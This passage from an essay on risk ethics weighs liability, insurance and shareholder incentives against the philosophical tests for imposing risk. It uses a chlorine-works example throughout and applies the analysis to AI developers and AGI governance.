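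*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026), which introduces the bill, argues that a single failure could do more damage than any victim, user or insurer could absorb. That is a good reason not to leave the loss with victims. But the developer may also be unable to pay for all the damage, so strict liability alone might not make it careful enough.

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, would rely more on contracts between developers and their customers. He cites research that casts doubt on whether lawsuits make companies careful at all, but accepts that contracts do not deal with catastrophes. A reader replied that someone has to bear the loss when an AI system injures a bystander, and that the developer could have prevented the injury more easily than the bystander. The Bestfoods study offers some evidence that liability makes companies more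 careful, though only with routine waste.

Insurers have begun to withdraw from AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. According to the *Financial Times*, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked regulators in 2025 to let them exclude claims involving AI, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, but developers also have trouble finding large amounts of cover. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million, though one of its sources thought the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for less than 1 per cent of a $50 billion disaster.

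Insurers worry most that one fault in a widely used model could cause thousands of losses at once. They can manage separate accidents more easily, because premiums from many customers pay for the few who have one. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue therefore limits his proposal to physical injuries that are unrelated enough to insure. He proposes that AI companies pay fixed benefits without a trial, as American employers do for injuries at work. This might suit crashes by self-driving cars, but not a disaster that bankrupts the insurer.

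*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making the leading developers collectively liable for catastrophes, partly so that they would monitor one another. This resembles the shared layer of the Price-Anderson Act and has the same weakness, that careful companies pay for a reckless one. Monitoring may also be harder than in nuclear power, because AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods, while electricity companies often serve different regions and can show each other their plants.

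In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes adding punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. This would charge the developer for the risk of a disaster too large for it to pay for. Suppose a developer can pay for only $1 billion of a $50 billion disaster, and the flaw that might cause it is 100 times as likely to cause a $10 million accident. Charging an extra $490 million for each small accident would, on average, equal the $49 billion that victims of the disaster could never collect. The developer could pay the charge while it was still in business, and would have good reason to find the flaw before it caused any accident.

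American courts would have to change their practice to do this. They normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that such damages should rarely reach ten times the ordinary damages. Here they would be 49 times as large. A legislature could create a separate charge, but a court would still have to estimate how likely the disaster had been, and Pigou's tax collector lacked that figure too. And if the disaster comes before any smaller accident, the developer will have paid nothing extra.

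## Does it help if the shareholders are also the people at risk?

Liability is meant to make shareholders pay for harm to other people, so it would hardly be needed if they suffered the harm themselves. An owner who lives with her children beside the company's chlorine tanks has reason to fear a leak, whatever a court might award. But most owners' share of the company is much larger or much smaller than the share of the harm they would bear, and that difference determines how much risk they will accept.

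### Owning a share and bearing a share

The American chlorine company, with its profit G of $100 million and assets A of $1 billion, would leave $49 billion of the $50 billion harm, D, uncompensated after a release. Suppose an owner holds a share s of the company and bears a share h of that uncompensated harm. Without an accident she gains sG. After one she loses sA on her shares and suffers h(D − A) herself. If outsiders gain nothing from the store, it pays for her on average if

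(1 − p)sG − p[sA + h(D − A)] > 0, which means p < G / (G + A + (h/s)(D − A))

Her limit depends only on the ratio h/s. If she bears none of the harm, the last term is zero and the limit is the shareholders' 9.1 per cent. If h equals s, the denominator becomes G + D and the limit is the social threshold of 0.2 per cent. No other ratio gives that figure, because a higher h/s always means a lower limit.

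Suppose a million people live in the city and share the danger equally. Each bears a millionth of the uncompensated harm, or $49,000 on average.

| Owner | h/s | Highest chance of a release she would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Investor who lives elsewhere | 0 | 9.1% |
| Resident with 10% of the company | 0.00001 | 9.1% |
| Resident with $100,000 of shares | 0.01 | 6.3% |
| Resident with $10,000 of shares | 0.1 | 1.7% |
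| Resident with $1,000 of shares | 1 | 0.2% |
| Resident with $100 of shares | 10 | 0.02% |

The resident with 10 per cent of the company has $100 million of shares to lose, so another $49,000 makes almost no difference to her. Even if she dreaded her own death 100 times as much as the calculation assumes, her limit would fall only to 8.7 per cent. She would want the social threshold only if she bore a tenth of the uncompensated harm, which is $4.9 billion. The resident with $100 of shares is too cautious and would refuse a store that did more good than harm in total.

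### Why exposed owners might sell

The city could create the right match by giving every resident $1,000 of shares. They would all vote for a limit of 0.2 per cent, but they might soon sell their shares.

Suppose the chance of a release is 1 per cent, and the residents have voted not to build. An investor who lives elsewhere calculates that the store would raise the company's value to him from $1 billion to $1.089 billion, and he offers $1.05 billion for it. Each resident would receive $50 more than her shares are worth, but once he built the store she would bear an average of $490 in uncompensated harm. Together the residents should refuse, but each can reason that her own $1,000 of shares will not decide the outcome, so she may as well take the $50.

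In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, the economists Hart and Zingales (2017) use the term "amoral drift" for what happens when a bidder buys a clean company and makes it dirty to raise its profit. The reverse doesn't work, because someone who bought a profitable dirty company to clean it up would pay a price based on the high profit and then earn a lower one. They think the problem is less serious than it was, because American companies' takeover defences now usually force a bidder to win a vote first. But ordinary share sales need no vote, and a resident who needs money may sell at any time.

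Hart and Zingales hope that shareholders will be moved by conscience. Their model assumes that the damage does not reach the shareholders, but that each gives it some weight λ between 0 and 1 when deciding how to vote. Suppose a company can earn $150 and cause $60 of pollution damage, or earn $100 and cause none. The clean option gives up $50 of profit to prevent $60 of damage, so a shareholder will vote for it if her λ is above 5/6.

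In the formula for the chlorine store, λ replaces h/s. An investor on another continent who gives strangers' losses a tenth of the weight of her own would accept a 1.7 per cent chance of a release, the same as the resident with $10,000 of shares. Hart and Zingales conclude that companies should pursue what their shareholders want, including what they want for other people, and should let shareholders vote on broad policy.

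The economist Milton Friedman argued that a company should make money and leave its shareholders to do good with the proceeds. Hart and Zingales accept this for charity, because a shareholder can give as easily as the company can. But Friedman's argument fails when nobody can undo the damage, as with 5,000 deaths.

However, shareholders' consciences offer little protection if shareholders aren't asked to decide. In this model, they will pay full price for shares in a polluting company as long as they had no part in the decision to pollute. In practice, shareholders almost never vote on what chance of disaster is acceptable.

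### Investors who own a little of everything

Someone with a pension fund may own a small part of nearly every listed company. If one of them causes a large enough disaster, she loses money on the others. *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (Armour and Gordon, 2014) gives the example of a bank worth $1 million. Its manager owns half the shares, and diversified investors who also hold $100 million of shares in other companies own the other half. A risky strategy has a 90 per cent chance of earning $333,000 and a 10 per cent chance of destroying the bank, which would also cut the value of all other shares by 10 per cent.

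The manager gains $100,000 on average from the strategy. The diversified investors gain the same on their bank shares but lose an average of $1 million on everything else, so they are $900,000 worse off. If the chance of failure could vary, the manager would accept up to 25 per cent and the investors only up to 1.6 per cent.

The stock market does not correct this. An investor who sells her bank shares still suffers if the bank fails, and gives up her part of the profit. The bank's share price can therefore rise even as the bank becomes more dangerous to its own shareholders. Armour and Gordon would make managers and directors of such banks personally liable for careless oversight of risk, though they are much more confident about the problem than about this remedy.

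Their argument works best for banks, because a bank failure reduces other companies' profits. A chlorine release that killed 5,000 people in one city might hardly affect a worldwide portfolio. The investor's h includes only the harm that reaches the companies she owns, unless she or her family live nearby. Armour and Gordon also think courts do more to restrain other industries, where the harm is usually more direct. BP, for example, had recorded $42.7 billion in costs from its Gulf of Mexico oil spill by 2013.

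Climate change affects most companies. In *Externalities and the Common Owner*, Condon (2021) imagines BlackRock, the world's largest fund manager, forcing Exxon and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40 per cent. If both companies' share prices fell by 20 per cent, BlackRock's funds would lose $6.3 billion. Using a standard model of climate and the economy, she estimates that the cut would prevent $9.7 billion of damage to the funds' other holdings. The funds would gain overall, although anyone who owned only oil shares would lose.

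Condon calls this an oversimplification, and the conclusion would reverse if the damage prevented were about a third smaller. The calculation also discounts future damage at 7 per cent a year, so a dollar of harm 80 years away counts for less than half a cent. The funds' ideal level of emissions would not be the best one for society either, since they disregard harm that never lowers a company's profits. They might even gain from a cut at the expense of oil customers, because the price of oil rises if oil companies all produce less.

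### How the large funds vote

The investors in these examples rarely cast their own votes, because a fund manager does it for them. The three largest managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, hold roughly 20 per cent of the American stock market, according to Semafor's *Activist investors are losing the Big Three*.

Armour and Gordon doubt that such managers will restrain dangerous companies. Clients compare a fund with its competitors, and a general disaster would hurt the competitors just as much. A manager who prevents one pays for all the work but shares the benefit with every rival. A manager who charges 0.1 per cent a year also earns only about $1 million a year in fees from saving clients $1 billion.

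Legal duties may also discourage fund managers from restraining a dangerous company. A manager that restrains Exxon to benefit its broad funds may harm clients who chose its energy fund, and Condon notes that managers customarily vote all their funds the same way. A pension fund with a single pool of money avoids that conflict, because all its members own the same mix of investments. But American law requires private pension funds to act solely in their members' interest, which Hart and Zingales say managers generally understand in financial terms. The directors of the dangerous company owe their duty to that company and not to its shareholders' other investments, though courts seldom second-guess them.

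Funds seemed to be overcoming these obstacles when Condon's article first appeared in 2020. In 2017, proposals asking energy companies to report how they would fare if governments limited warming to two degrees won an average of 41 per cent of the vote. In *The New Corporate Governance*, Hart and Zingales (2022) still described a dramatic increase in shareholders' engagement with environmental and social issues.

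Since then, support has fallen sharply. ESG Dive reports that BlackRock backed over 40 per cent of environmental and social proposals in 2021, about 21 per cent in 2022 and 4 per cent in 2024. In 2025 it backed seven out of 358, including two of the 129 on climate and nature. Average support from all shareholders fell from 18.8 per cent in 2023 to 11.6 per cent in 2025, according to *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). Alliance Advisors' *2026 U.S. Post Season Report* (2026) found that average support levelled off in 2026, when companies received the fewest shareholder proposals in over ten years. The Forum's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) reports that no environmental proposal won a majority in 2025 or 2026.

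These figures are a rough guide to how funds treat danger to outsiders. Environmental and social proposals cover many subjects besides risk, and some come from conservative groups that want companies to do less. The proposals may have got worse, and managers can press a company in private. But the damage that climate change threatens to do to a broad portfolio did not shrink by nine tenths between 2021 and 2025. If BlackRock had been voting for these proposals to protect its other holdings, it is hard to see why it would have stopped.

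Differences between managers also suggest that a manager's own policy and the politics around it affect its votes more than exposure to the harm does. Georgeson's *2025 investor voting report* found that Northern Trust backed about 38.5 per cent of social proposals, and State Street and Fidelity about 15.6 per cent. Follow This, a group that campaigns for climate resolutions, says that Legal & General supported 42 per cent of them. If exposure decided the votes, managers with broadly similar holdings should vote alike.

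Those politics have become hostile. ESG Post's *BlackRock backs fewer than 2% of environmental and social proposals* reports that Texas and other states have sued the three largest asset managers. The states accuse them of using their holdings in coal companies to reduce output and raise prices, which is close to the abuse Condon warned about. BlackRock says it votes in its clients' long-term financial interests.

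### Bostrom's open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Bostrom (2025) proposes governing the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of the mental work people do) through widely held companies. One or more companies would build it and sell shares to people, funds and governments worldwide, perhaps with a cap of 20 per cent for any one country. Founders and other important parties might get the shares with the most votes. Laws and treaties would make it hard for any government to seize the companies.

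Bostrom hopes that foreign rivals who could buy shares in the project would have less reason to race against or sabotage it. He also prefers well-tested property law to an institution invented in a hurry. Introducing the model on the forum LessWrong, he calls it "basically the status quo" and says he has no great conviction about it.

He suggests that AI may affect shareholders' lives so deeply that the company would consider more than their profits, which would mean that h is large. But he does not leave safety to the shareholders, since the host government could still ban a product or halt development until the company met the government's standards.

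Bostrom concedes that ownership would be unequal, but asks "compared to what?" He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. If the United States nationalised the project and gave every American an equal stake, the coefficient would be about 0.96, because 95.8 per cent of humanity would have no stake.

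For setting a risk limit, though, the holdings of the people who win the vote matter more than the Gini coefficient. Bostrom reports that the richest 1 per cent own almost half of the world's wealth, and shares are probably even more concentrated. If people invested in the AI company in proportion to their other shares, this group would cast about half the votes, and its members would hold on average about 50 times an equal share. Each American would hold about 24 times an equal share of the nationalised project. The company's deciding voters might therefore be further from s = h in Bostrom's model than American voters would be under nationalisation. This assumes that American voters would control a national project, but Bostrom points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project.

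Separating votes from profits could help, because s in the formula is a share of the profit. A trustee with many votes and little claim on the profit would want a much stricter limit than an ordinary shareholder. Bostrom would like charities that serve all of humanity to hold a significant part of the company. Giving founders extra votes would have the opposite effect if they also kept a large claim on the profit.

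Some critics object that the model would reward founders and early investors for making the world more dangerous. Defenders reply that these people invested under the existing rules, and that governments could still tax very large fortunes more heavily. One critic would accept the model if it greatly diluted the existing owners' shares and made the company spend most of the new investment on safety. Others doubt that a company built to serve its shareholders should make decisions about everyone's survival. Bostrom's best answer to them is that the government can stop the company, but this relies on someone other than the shareholders to set the limit on risk.

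### Who holds the shares

Americans own more shares than most people, but they own them very unequally. In 2022 the Federal Reserve found that 58 per cent of American families held shares, including those in retirement accounts. The poorer half of the population owns about 1 per cent of all shares held by Americans, and according to Bostrom, the richest 1 per cent own 54 per cent. If Americans owned the chlorine company in those proportions and all faced the same danger from it, an average member of the richest 1 per cent would hold 54 times an equal share and would accept a 5 per cent chance of a release.

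Companies normally count votes by share, not by person, so adding small owners may change nothing. Suppose an investor who lived elsewhere held 51 per cent of the company and a million residents held the rest equally. Each resident would want to limit the risk to about 0.1 per cent, but the investor would want a limit of 9.1 per cent and would outvote all of them together.

Many of the people at risk own no shares, so they lack even this ineffective vote. A child in the city is in as much danger as an adult but seldom owns shares. People in poor countries own few shares in the foreign companies whose products might harm them. Bostrom suggests that governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares on their behalf. Norway's sovereign wealth fund already holds about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares for present and future Norwegians, but Norway could afford them because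 it had oil. People not yet born can own shares only through a trustee, whom they can neither choose nor dismiss.

### Would the founders die too?

People who trust AI companies to set their own limits sometimes point out that a catastrophe would kill the founders and their families along with everyone else. This is reasonable evidence that the founders are sincere. A founder who expected to die would probably stop, so one who carries on most likely believes the danger is small or that stopping would not reduce it.

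But sharing the danger only makes the founder's h equal to everyone else's, while her s may be millions of times larger. Suppose a release from the chlorine store would kill everyone in the city, including a founder who owns 10 per cent of the company. If the store succeeds, she gains $10 million and a resident with $1,000 of shares gains $100. Suppose also that each considers her own death as bad as losing $1 billion and ignores the value of her shares after she dies. The founder would accept up to about one chance in 100 of a release, and the resident up to about one in 10 million.

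If both valued their lives twice as highly, both limits would roughly halve, and the founder's would still be about 100,000 times the resident's. A rich founder may value an extra dollar less than the resident does, but she would have to value it about 100,000 times less to want the same limit. She may also want things that only success can bring, such as fame. Each calculation counts only the person's own death.

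Passengers find it reassuring that the pilot is on the plane, partly because she earns about the same whether she flies through a storm or around it. If the airline offered her $10 million to fly through it, her presence would reassure them much less.

Competition makes the founder's fear even less likely to stop her. If she expects a rival to build something just as dangerous, stopping would cost her the whole profit and hardly improve her chance of survival. Hart and Zingales ask, without settling the question, whether it is morally acceptable to do something bad because others would do it anyway. The founder may decide that it is, but the residents would then face the danger from both companies.

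## Is a good balance of benefit over harm enough, or must those at risk agree?

The level of risk a founder or shareholder would accept for herself does not settle whether she may impose that risk on other people. Philosophers have proposed several tests for when someone may impose a risk on others, and they give different results even in a simple case.

Suppose the British chlorine works has now fitted its shut-off valve. A major release has one chance in 10,000 a year and would kill 30 of the 3,000 people on the estate, so each resident has one chance in a million a year of dying this way. That is about a twenty-fifth of the average British person's chance of dying on the roads. The board has adopted one in a million a year as its limit. The owners make about £4 million a year. The residents get none of it and had no vote on the limit, so in Hansson's terms they are exposed to the risk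 without deciding on it or benefiting from it. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the risk costs the residents £6,000 a year in total, or £2 each.

### Adding up gains and losses

A utilitarian judges an action by its effect on everyone's welfare added together. The works is easy to justify on that test, because £4 million is far more than £6,000, and it makes no difference who set the limit. But a utilitarian also expects the board to adopt safety measures that are worth more than they cost. If an alarm costing £1,000 a year would halve the deaths in a release, it would be worth £3,000 a year, and the board would be wrong to leave it out however profitable the works was.

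In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a similar test, under which a change is an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. The owners could pay every resident £2 a year and keep £3,994,000, so the works passes even if the owners pay nothing. Kaldor thought that whether the winners should actually pay was a political question, on which economists had no special authority.

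A resident may fairly object that it does her no good that the owners could have paid her. The usual answer is that governments apply the test to thousands of projects, and most people gain more from them over a lifetime than they lose. This is plausible for people whose gains and losses fall more or less at random, but less plausible for those who live next to a plant because they cannot afford to live anywhere else, since the next plant will probably be built near them too.

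The calculation also permits much more danger than the board has chosen. If no better precaution existed, the profit would outweigh the harm until each resident faced about a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying each year. *Risk Ethics* objects that, in this kind of calculation, a large enough advantage to one person can justify any disadvantage to another.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives a starker example. Someone has to choose between exposing one person to a 90 per cent chance of death and exposing 100 people to a 1 per cent chance each. On average the first option kills 0.9 people and the second kills one, so anyone who minimises expected deaths must choose the first. Utilitarians can avoid this conclusion because their theory does not require them to rank risks by averages. They could give extra weight to very high individual risks, or to disasters that kill many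 people at once. That would make the residents safer but still give them no say in the decision.

### A right not to be endangered

Someone who believes in rights starts with the resident rather than the total of benefits and harms. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, treats a person's rights as a boundary around her and asks why paying compensation does not always make it permissible to cross. He gives several reasons. People would fear some crossings even if they were sure of payment, some injuries may be beyond compensation, and the person who causes them may be unable to pay.

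He also distinguishes full compensation, which is just enough to leave the victim glad, on balance, that the thing happened, from market compensation, which is what she would have obtained by bargaining beforehand. For the residents, £2 a year might be full compensation. But if the works had needed their permission, they might have held out for £500 each, which would have cost the owners £1.5 million and still left them £2.5 million. Owners who pay only full compensation keep all the gains that they would have had to share in a bargain.

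Nozick saw that risk is a problem for this view. If killing the resident violates her rights, it is unclear how small a chance of killing her also violates them. He noted that in his own tradition even stealing a penny violates someone's rights, so there is no obvious reason to ignore small risks. Yet a right against every risk would forbid driving, since every car trip slightly raises other people's chance of dying.

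McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, replies that we do have a right against all risk, but not an absolute one. He imagines a man who suddenly needs some of his absent neighbour's medicine to stay alive. The man may take it, but he then owes compensation. Other people may override a right if the good they do sufficiently outweighs the burden on its holder. A small risk needs only a small benefit to justify it, so a drive in the country is permissible even if it imposes a one-in-a-million risk of death on someone who lives by the road. Perhaps no benefit can justify risks as large as those from heavy radiation exposure.

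McCarthy's view would probably also permit the works, which does much more good than one Sunday drive. But the number of people exposed matters too, so a board cannot defend its limit by citing only the risk to each resident. McCarthy imagines a man who can get rid of a chemical by imposing a risk of one in 100,000 on a single neighbour, or one in a million on each of a million people. He thinks that if the first is wrong, so is the second.

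The same view does not easily explain why most people would condemn a man who plays Russian roulette on a stranger with a million-chamber gun, since the stranger's risk is no greater than from the Sunday drive. McCarthy suggests that intentions make the difference. Smith (2024), in *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition*, suggests that "risk" has a second meaning, based on what is normal, not what is probable. Roughly, an outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. A death from the roulette would need none, because the bullet was simply in that chamber, but a death from careful driving would usually need one, such as a burst tyre or some other fault. By this measure, a plant that might kill someone if its valve failed differs from one whose ordinary fumes would kill the same number.

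Judith Jarvis Thomson's essay *Imposing Risks* considers what follows if the harm does occur. In her example, she turns on her stove and, by a freak accident, this kills her neighbour. Thomson held that she was permitted to turn on the stove, but also that she ought not to have caused the death. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, prefers the philosopher John Oberdiek's view, which judges people by what a reasonable person would have found out beforehand. This seems right for a limit on risk, because the board has to choose the limit before anyone knows whether there will be a release.

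Under McCarthy's theory, the owners would have to either pay each resident every year for the risk or compensate the victims in full after any release. He prefers the second option, which requires far fewer payments and works even if nobody knows how likely a release is. But, like any award of damages, it protects the residents only if the company can pay, and it does nothing for those who die.

McCarthy adds that even someone who is justified in imposing a risk should normally ask for consent first, unless asking would be too difficult, as it would be for a driver who had to ask everyone along the road. The board could easily have asked the 3,000 people, who all live on one estate, so it should at least have done that, though on this view it did not need them all to agree.

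### Individual and collective consent

A stricter view is that the works may endanger only people who have agreed to it. But that gives each resident a veto. Even if each were 99.9 per cent likely to agree, the chance that all 3,000 would agree is only about 5 per cent. And if residents may veto the works, they may also veto one another's cars and gas boilers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the result as a society of stalemates. A stalemate can also be dangerous, for instance if the town needs the chlorine to make its water safe.

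Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to if they did not know who they would be. In the economist John Harsanyi's version, everyone has an equal chance of being anyone. A sensible person would then choose the arrangement with the highest average welfare and approve the works, for the same reasons as the utilitarian. In John Rawls's version, people know nothing about the odds and choose the arrangement whose worst-off member does best. They might reject the works if the worst-off person is someone killed in a release, but accept it if that person is someone who would have no clean water without it. However, Rawls meant the test for the basic institutions of a society, not for individual factories.

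Hypothetical agreement can show that a risk is reasonable, but not that anyone accepted it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all. If the resident did not agree, it is irrelevant that a wiser or less well-informed version of her would have agreed.

A community can actually give or refuse collective consent. In Finland, a nuclear facility needs the approval of the host municipality's council, and Eurajoki's council approved a repository for spent fuel in 2000. The estate could vote in the same way. If 1,600 residents voted for the works and 1,400 against, the works would still endanger 1,400 people who had refused. But unlike the board, everyone who voted for the works would face the same danger. The vote would mean little if the company had hidden a broken sensor or threatened to close the only large employer in town. Somebody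 would also have to decide who gets a vote, and that may determine the result. The estate might refuse, while the whole city, which drinks the water but lives upwind, might agree.

### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson tries to explain when someone may endanger others without asking each of them, which he calls the exemption problem. Like McCarthy, he assumes that everyone has a right not to be put at risk, but that others may sometimes override it. His solution starts with reciprocity. One person may put another at risk by driving because the other may do the same in return. In a modern society the exchange has to cover different kinds of risk and benefit, so he asks whether the whole system of risk-taking is equitable and works to the exposed person's advantage.

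This requires more than a total benefit that exceeds the total harm. The owners may not justify the risk to the resident by their own profit, because it does her no good. They could point out that she uses clean water and many other things that factories produce near other people's homes. If the same limit applied everywhere and dangerous plants were spread fairly evenly, she might well be better off than in a country where no company could put anyone at risk. But if 20 such plants surround her housing estate and none is within 50 miles of the owners' houses, she bears other people's share of the risk as well as her own, and a limit of one in a million for each plant would not make that fair.

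The weakness of Hansson's test is that its result depends on what counts as the system. A company will want to include the whole industrial economy, since almost everyone gains something from it, while a resident may include only one factory, which gives her nothing. But the test requires the system to be equitable, so it isn't enough for her to be better off than she would be with no industry at all. She can compare her position with a fairer arrangement of the same industry, such as one that gave her a share of the profits, set stricter limits near crowded estates, or put the factory on another site. Her exposure is hard to defend if one of these changes would make her better off without making anyone else much worse off.

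### Complaints one at a time

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), gives another reason to reject the utilitarian method of adding up benefits and harms across people. It holds that an action is right if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Scanlon tests a principle by comparing individual people's complaints about it, so a very large number of small benefits to different people cannot simply be added up to outweigh one person's death. Contractualists disagree about whether to judge complaints by people's prospects beforehand (ex ante) or by what happens to them (ex post).

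Suppose we judge the strength of people's complaints by what eventually happens. If there is a release, a resident loses her life, while closing the works would have cost an owner some of his income. Her complaint is far stronger, however unlikely the release was, so the works must close. But the same argument would close airports and stop most road-building. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes this as one side of a dilemma. The other side is that if contractualists consider only people's prospects beforehand, they can permit ordinary risks, but it becomes unclear how their advice differs from cost-benefit analysis. James nevertheless recommends judging by prospects.

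In *Contractualism and social risk*, Johann Frick (2015) imagines a million children who will all die of a virus without a vaccine. One vaccine would save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9 per cent chance of perfect health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. If every child had the second vaccine, about 1,000 would die. Frick still thinks it can be justified to all of them, because before anyone knows who will die, it is the better choice for each child.

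The works differs from the vaccine because the people at risk are not the people who benefit. Comparing prospects one person at a time then gives odd results. If four owners share the £4 million, each has £1 million a year at stake against a resident's £2 worth of danger, and the works may run. If four million shareholders split it equally, each has only £1 at stake, so every resident has a stronger complaint than any shareholder and the works must close, even though the total profit and the danger are the same. A contractualist can avoid this by counting other people's complaints, such as the fitter's if he would lose his job. But if only the profit is counted, it would be strange for owners' permission to endanger their neighbours to depend on the number of owners.

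Judging by prospects also makes the verdict depend on what is known about who would be harmed. Suppose engineers discover that the 30 people who would die in a release are those at the bottom of the hill, where the gas would collect. Each of them now has one chance in 10,000 a year of dying and a much stronger complaint, though the tank and the number of likely deaths are the same. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, treats this as a serious fault. He would count both the harms that people eventually suffer and the risks they have to live under. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante version also cannot explain why the eventual victims should receive compensation. If the resident had no complaint about a £2 risk, it is hard to see why her family would have one when she dies from it.

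In 2012 the legal scholar Barbara Fried argued that contractualists cannot deal with ordinary risks without some of the adding up they set out to avoid. The example of the small shareholders suggests that she is right. Contractualists still have good reason to insist that someone explain the limit to the resident, and a board that considered only the company's losses would have no explanation to give her.

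### Living at the board's mercy

So far the residents have mostly objected to how much danger they face or how little they get in return. Republican philosophers, who study freedom from other people's power, raise a different objection. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces it to Roman ideas of liberty. A slave whose lenient master lets him do as he likes is still not free, because the master could change his mind. Pettit calls this condition domination.

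Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, apply the idea to risk. They argue that a company dominates people if it can endanger them at will and without a significant penalty, while they have no effective way to resist. This can be true even if nobody gets hurt. In Chandler, Arizona, some people slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One father, whose ten-year-old son had nearly been hit, told the *New York Times*, "I do not want to be their real-world mistake." Companies had moved such tests from California to Arizona to avoid stricter rules, and no law required anyone to consult the residents.

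On the estate, the board could raise its limit tenfold next year. Even if it has no plans to do so, the residents depend on its goodwill. Paying them £2 each, or even £500, would not change that. Inspectors can close the British works and residents can sue, so its power is limited, and Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that domination comes in degrees. The objection applies most strongly to new technologies with few rules or inspectors.

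Someone who throws a frisbee in a park also puts strangers at risk without asking them. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that this may involve a little domination, but that the benefits can outweigh it. That reply relies on weighing benefits again, which is hard to reconcile with their earlier claim that a dominating risk is likely to be wrong whatever its benefits. It would be more consistent to treat domination as a serious objection that grows stronger with the size of the danger and the inequality of power. On that view, the works would need public control but throwing a frisbee would not.

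Not everyone thinks the problem is a loss of freedom. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, to whom Pettit is replying, holds that people have a claim not to be made anyone's inferior. *Imposing Risks: A Morally Risky Affair* adds exploitation, which means taking unfair advantage of another person's vulnerability. A company might do this by choosing an estate whose residents cannot afford a lawyer. On any of these views, the residents could reasonably object to the board's role even if they thought one in a million was the right level of risk.

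Democratic control is a partial remedy, because residents who can vote, appeal and remove officials are no longer entirely at someone else's mercy. But three thousand residents in a country of nearly 70 million can lose every vote, and a government that wants cheap chlorine may treat them no better than the board did. They need ways to challenge a decision, such as public hearings and courts, as well as a vote.

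### The case for the owners

Milton Friedman wrote in 1970 that a company's only social responsibility is to increase its profits within the rules of the game, without deception or fraud. He argued that when executives spend more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interests justify, they are in effect taxing the shareholders and deciding how to spend the money, which is a job for elected governments. On this view, if the law allows a risk of one in a million, the board need not spend the owners' money on lowering it further.

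This is a serious argument, but it supports the owners less than it seems to. Friedman assumed that the rules would deal with harm to outsiders, and he accepted elsewhere that governments may have to act against pollution. If there is no rule, or the company has lobbied to weaken it, staying within the rules proves little. DuPont would fail his test anyway, since it hid what it knew about C8. His complaint about the executive also applies to the board of the works. If it is undemocratic for an unelected manager to decide how much of the shareholders' money should go to the public, it is at least as undemocratic for him to decide how much danger the public should face.

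The owners have another claim, because they put up the capital and will lose some of it if there is a release. That entitles them to decide what happens to their capital and, like the prospect of paying damages, gives them a reason to be careful. But a release would kill 30 residents as well as costing the company £20 million. If having something at stake gives people a say, the residents' claim is at least as good.

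The best argument for the owners is that decisions often go better when many people make them separately. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that much useful knowledge is scattered among people on the spot and that no central planner can collect it. The fitter, for example, knows about a sensor that the regulator doesn't know about. If 200 works try different precautions, they can learn from one another. A bad decision by one board also endangers only one estate, while a bad national rule endangers all of them. And a company that needed permission for every small risk would try fewer new things, including some that would have made its neighbours safer.

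Hayek's argument works well for deciding how to meet a limit. Engineers at the works are the right people to choose between a valve and a smaller tank. But they cannot determine from their knowledge of chlorine how much a neighbour's life should count against a dividend. The local knowledge relevant to that question includes what the residents value, and the board has no special access to it.

### Worldwide and permanent harm

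Suppose instead that a company's product had a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all eight billion people alive. Each person would face the same risk as a resident of the estate. A contractualist who looks only at the prospects of living people would find no complaint worth more than £2, which is a good reason to doubt that prospects are all that matters.

A utilitarian would see a large difference. The product would kill 8,000 people a year on average, a loss of £16 billion at the British value of a life, so a £4 million profit could not justify it. But a product that raised the world's income by a thousandth would be justified if only living people counted. If the loss of all future generations also counts, hardly any benefit would be enough. Philosophers disagree deeply about whether it does, because people who never exist have nobody to complain on their behalf.

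A risk of killing everyone is even harder to justify for those who require compensation or consent, because nobody would be left to pay or receive damages. People also can't move away from a worldwide danger as residents of an estate could, and most of those exposed have no vote in the country where the company operates. Hansson's test would be much harder to meet too, because the product would have to benefit people in countries where nobody could buy it, and those people would have no way to put a similar risk on the company's owners in return. If 1,000 companies claimed the same allowance, the yearly chance of everyone dying would be about one in 1,000.

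The argument for separate decisions no longer works, because one company's bad decision is enough to expose everyone to the harm, and the other companies cannot learn from the mistake. Suppose ten companies can each release the product, and each has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 65 per cent. Nick Bostrom and colleagues called this the unilateralist's curse in 2016. The more companies there are, the more likely it is that the most optimistic one decides for everybody.

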